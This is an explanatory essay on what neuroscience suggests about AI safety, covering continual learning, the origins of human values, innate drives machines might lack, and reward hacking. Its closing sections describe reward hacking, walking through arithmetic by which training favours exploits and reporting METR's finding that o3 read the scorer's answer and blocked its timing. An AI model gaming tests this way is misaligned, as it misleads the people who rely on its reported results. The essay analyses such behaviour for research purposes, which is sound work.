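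Machines would also have an advantage over people because they can be copied. A thousand copies that each worked for one day would have nearly three years of experience between them. If engineers could combine what the copies had learned, every copy would have all of it.

To learn on the job, a system has to keep learning after its release. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* points out that no current AI can do this fully, because a model's stored knowledge is fixed once training ends. A model can use whatever is in its context, and software can save notes for it, but neither changes its weights.

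Changing the weights tends to damage what the model already knows. If one task has raised a link to 1 and a new task needs the same link near 0, the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.3 lowers it to 0.34 in three trials. Performance on the old task then suffers, even though that task hasn't changed. One remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. The brain seems to do something similar when it replays past experience, and DeepMind borrowed the idea for a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games.

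In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a language model write study notes about a passage and then train on them, and rewarded it for notes that helped. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about new passages correctly without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. But with successive updates, it got worse at what it had learned earlier.

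Many AI researchers think this kind of learning is unnecessary, because a large enough model may already know enough. If they are wrong and companies adopt it, safety testing will become harder. Testers examine a model before its release, but a model that keeps learning may behave differently later, and copies in different workplaces could diverge.

### Where values come from

If people mostly learn their values, developers might be able to teach them to machines through training data and feedback. Cannell takes this view and calls control over training the most natural way to control the outcome. He proposes raising AI systems in simulated worlds that contain no computers, so they can't discover that they are in a simulation. Designs that behave well would move on to more realistic worlds and finally to the real one. This plan doesn't suit language models, which learn from text that discusses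 computers, simulations and tests of AI. Cannell accepts that researchers still have to work out how people acquire values.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes can't specify most human values directly. Genes can connect a detector for cute faces to the cells of the retina, because those cells are in predictable places. But people learn the concept of death, and nobody could predict which neurons will hold it. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that makes someone afraid when they think about death. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about status, cheating and family.

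Turner doubts that genes could rely on a concept's usual location in the brain, because the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. If a circuit depended on the concept of a person being in the usual place, it would miss the concept in blind people, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. He put the chance that genes can reach several interesting thoughts of this kind at 3 per cent, after earlier estimates of 4 and 8.

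That claim is too confident, because genes can use a crude stand-in for a learned concept. One reader gave the example of imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird tends to follow whatever roughly resembles a parent, then learns to recognise that individual in detail. This usually works, though goslings can attach themselves to a person instead.

Turner's argument matters for AI because engineers face the same problem. They can't attach a reward to a network's concept of a tree before the network has learned that concept. If evolution produced people who care about one another without solving this problem, engineers might not need to solve it either.

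The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that Turner's argument would also rule out hearts and spines, which genes build without having to locate them first. This misses Turner's point, because a heart doesn't depend on what its owner has learned. Miller's evidence from twins is more serious. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 on a political attitude and fraternal twins, who are genetically less alike, at 0.35. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.50, so genetic differences account for half of the variation between people. The twins' shared home accounts for another 10%.

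Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. Heritability averaged 0.49, and the shared home usually had a negligible effect. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, but Miller thinks Turner's view predicts that it should fall as experience accumulates.

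However, heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not how the brain produces a trait. Skill at mathematics is heritable, but algebra is too recent for natural selection to have built a circuit for it. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that people inherit different innate rewards and gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. On this account, heritability should rise with age, because adults have had more chances to encounter those ideas. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them before hearing of them. Quintin Pope, who works on the same theory as Turner, added that he expects genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that the theory is about how they do so.

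Miller answered that a person whose rewards were easy to change would be easy for others to exploit, so natural selection should have made the important ones resistant to change. This is plausible, and it suggests that our innate rewards include more than a few crude pleasures. But the twin studies are compatible with learned values. They are mainly evidence against the idea that parents can give their children whatever values they like.

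### Drives that machines would lack

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a learning system, which makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume and includes the cortex, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the learning system starts with almost no useful content, while the steering system is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Because these rewards differ between species, similar learning machinery leads a squirrel to bury nuts and a person to seek status.

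The steering system has no concept of a nut store or a colleague, so Byrnes has to explain how it can respond to what the learning system has learned. In his proposal, as Asterisk describes it, circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering system is about to do. A baby laughs when tickled because it senses a little danger but is basically safe. A circuit that learns to predict this laughter can later respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke. This is close to Pavlov's conditioning, with a thought in place of the bell, and it would let genes influence learned values without specifying where each concept will form. The details remain speculative, though some evidence fits. In young songbirds, for example, dopamine cells respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to copy.

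Byrnes sorts innate drives by whether AI would need them:

- Some, probably including curiosity, are necessary for general intelligence.
- Others, such as those behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, are part of human nature but not necessary for intelligence.
- Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

Byrnes supports the claim about social drives by pointing to highly capable sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but don't feel moved by it. Developers need to build in curiosity to make their systems work, and invented rewards are easy to program, but nobody yet knows how to program sympathy. Byrnes therefore expects machines to lack it by default. He also expects a system rewarded for a high bank balance to work well until it is clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

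The sociopath example is persuasive up to a point, but Byrnes acknowledges that even sociopaths have some social drives. His prediction also depends on developers abandoning language models for brain-like systems that learn continually from rewards, which he expects them to do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that today's models are poor at carrying out long plans on their own, which test scores don't show. Asterisk concludes that if language models are enough for advanced AI, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. A model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people who have social drives, and it might behave considerately without having those drives itself. It is unclear how well that behaviour would survive long training with other rewards.

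Rewards can teach a system to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Suppose an agent, an AI system that acts on its own, makes ten attempts at a task. Eight are honest, and two of those succeed. The other two exploit a flaw in the scoring program, and both succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, so training strengthens each success in proportion to 0.6 and weakens each failure in proportion to 0.4. The honest attempts total 2 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4, or −1.2, and the exploits total 2 × 0.6, or +1.2, so the agent becomes more likely to cheat.

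*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reports real cheating of this kind by OpenAI's o3, which sometimes exploited the scoring of programming tasks. One task was to write a fast program, and the scorer compared the program's answer with one it had already calculated. Instead of working out the answer, o3's program looked up the scorer's answer and returned it. It also kept the scorer from timing it properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

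METR's result fits what Byrnes fears from invented rewards, but it is weak evidence for his theory. METR tested a model that OpenAI had already trained, so the result doesn't show which part of the training produced the behaviour. The model could have learned from human text how people cheat on tests. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without reward training would be a better test. Students, who have every human drive, sometimes cheat in exams too, so the result is also almost no evidence about whether human intelligence is associative.
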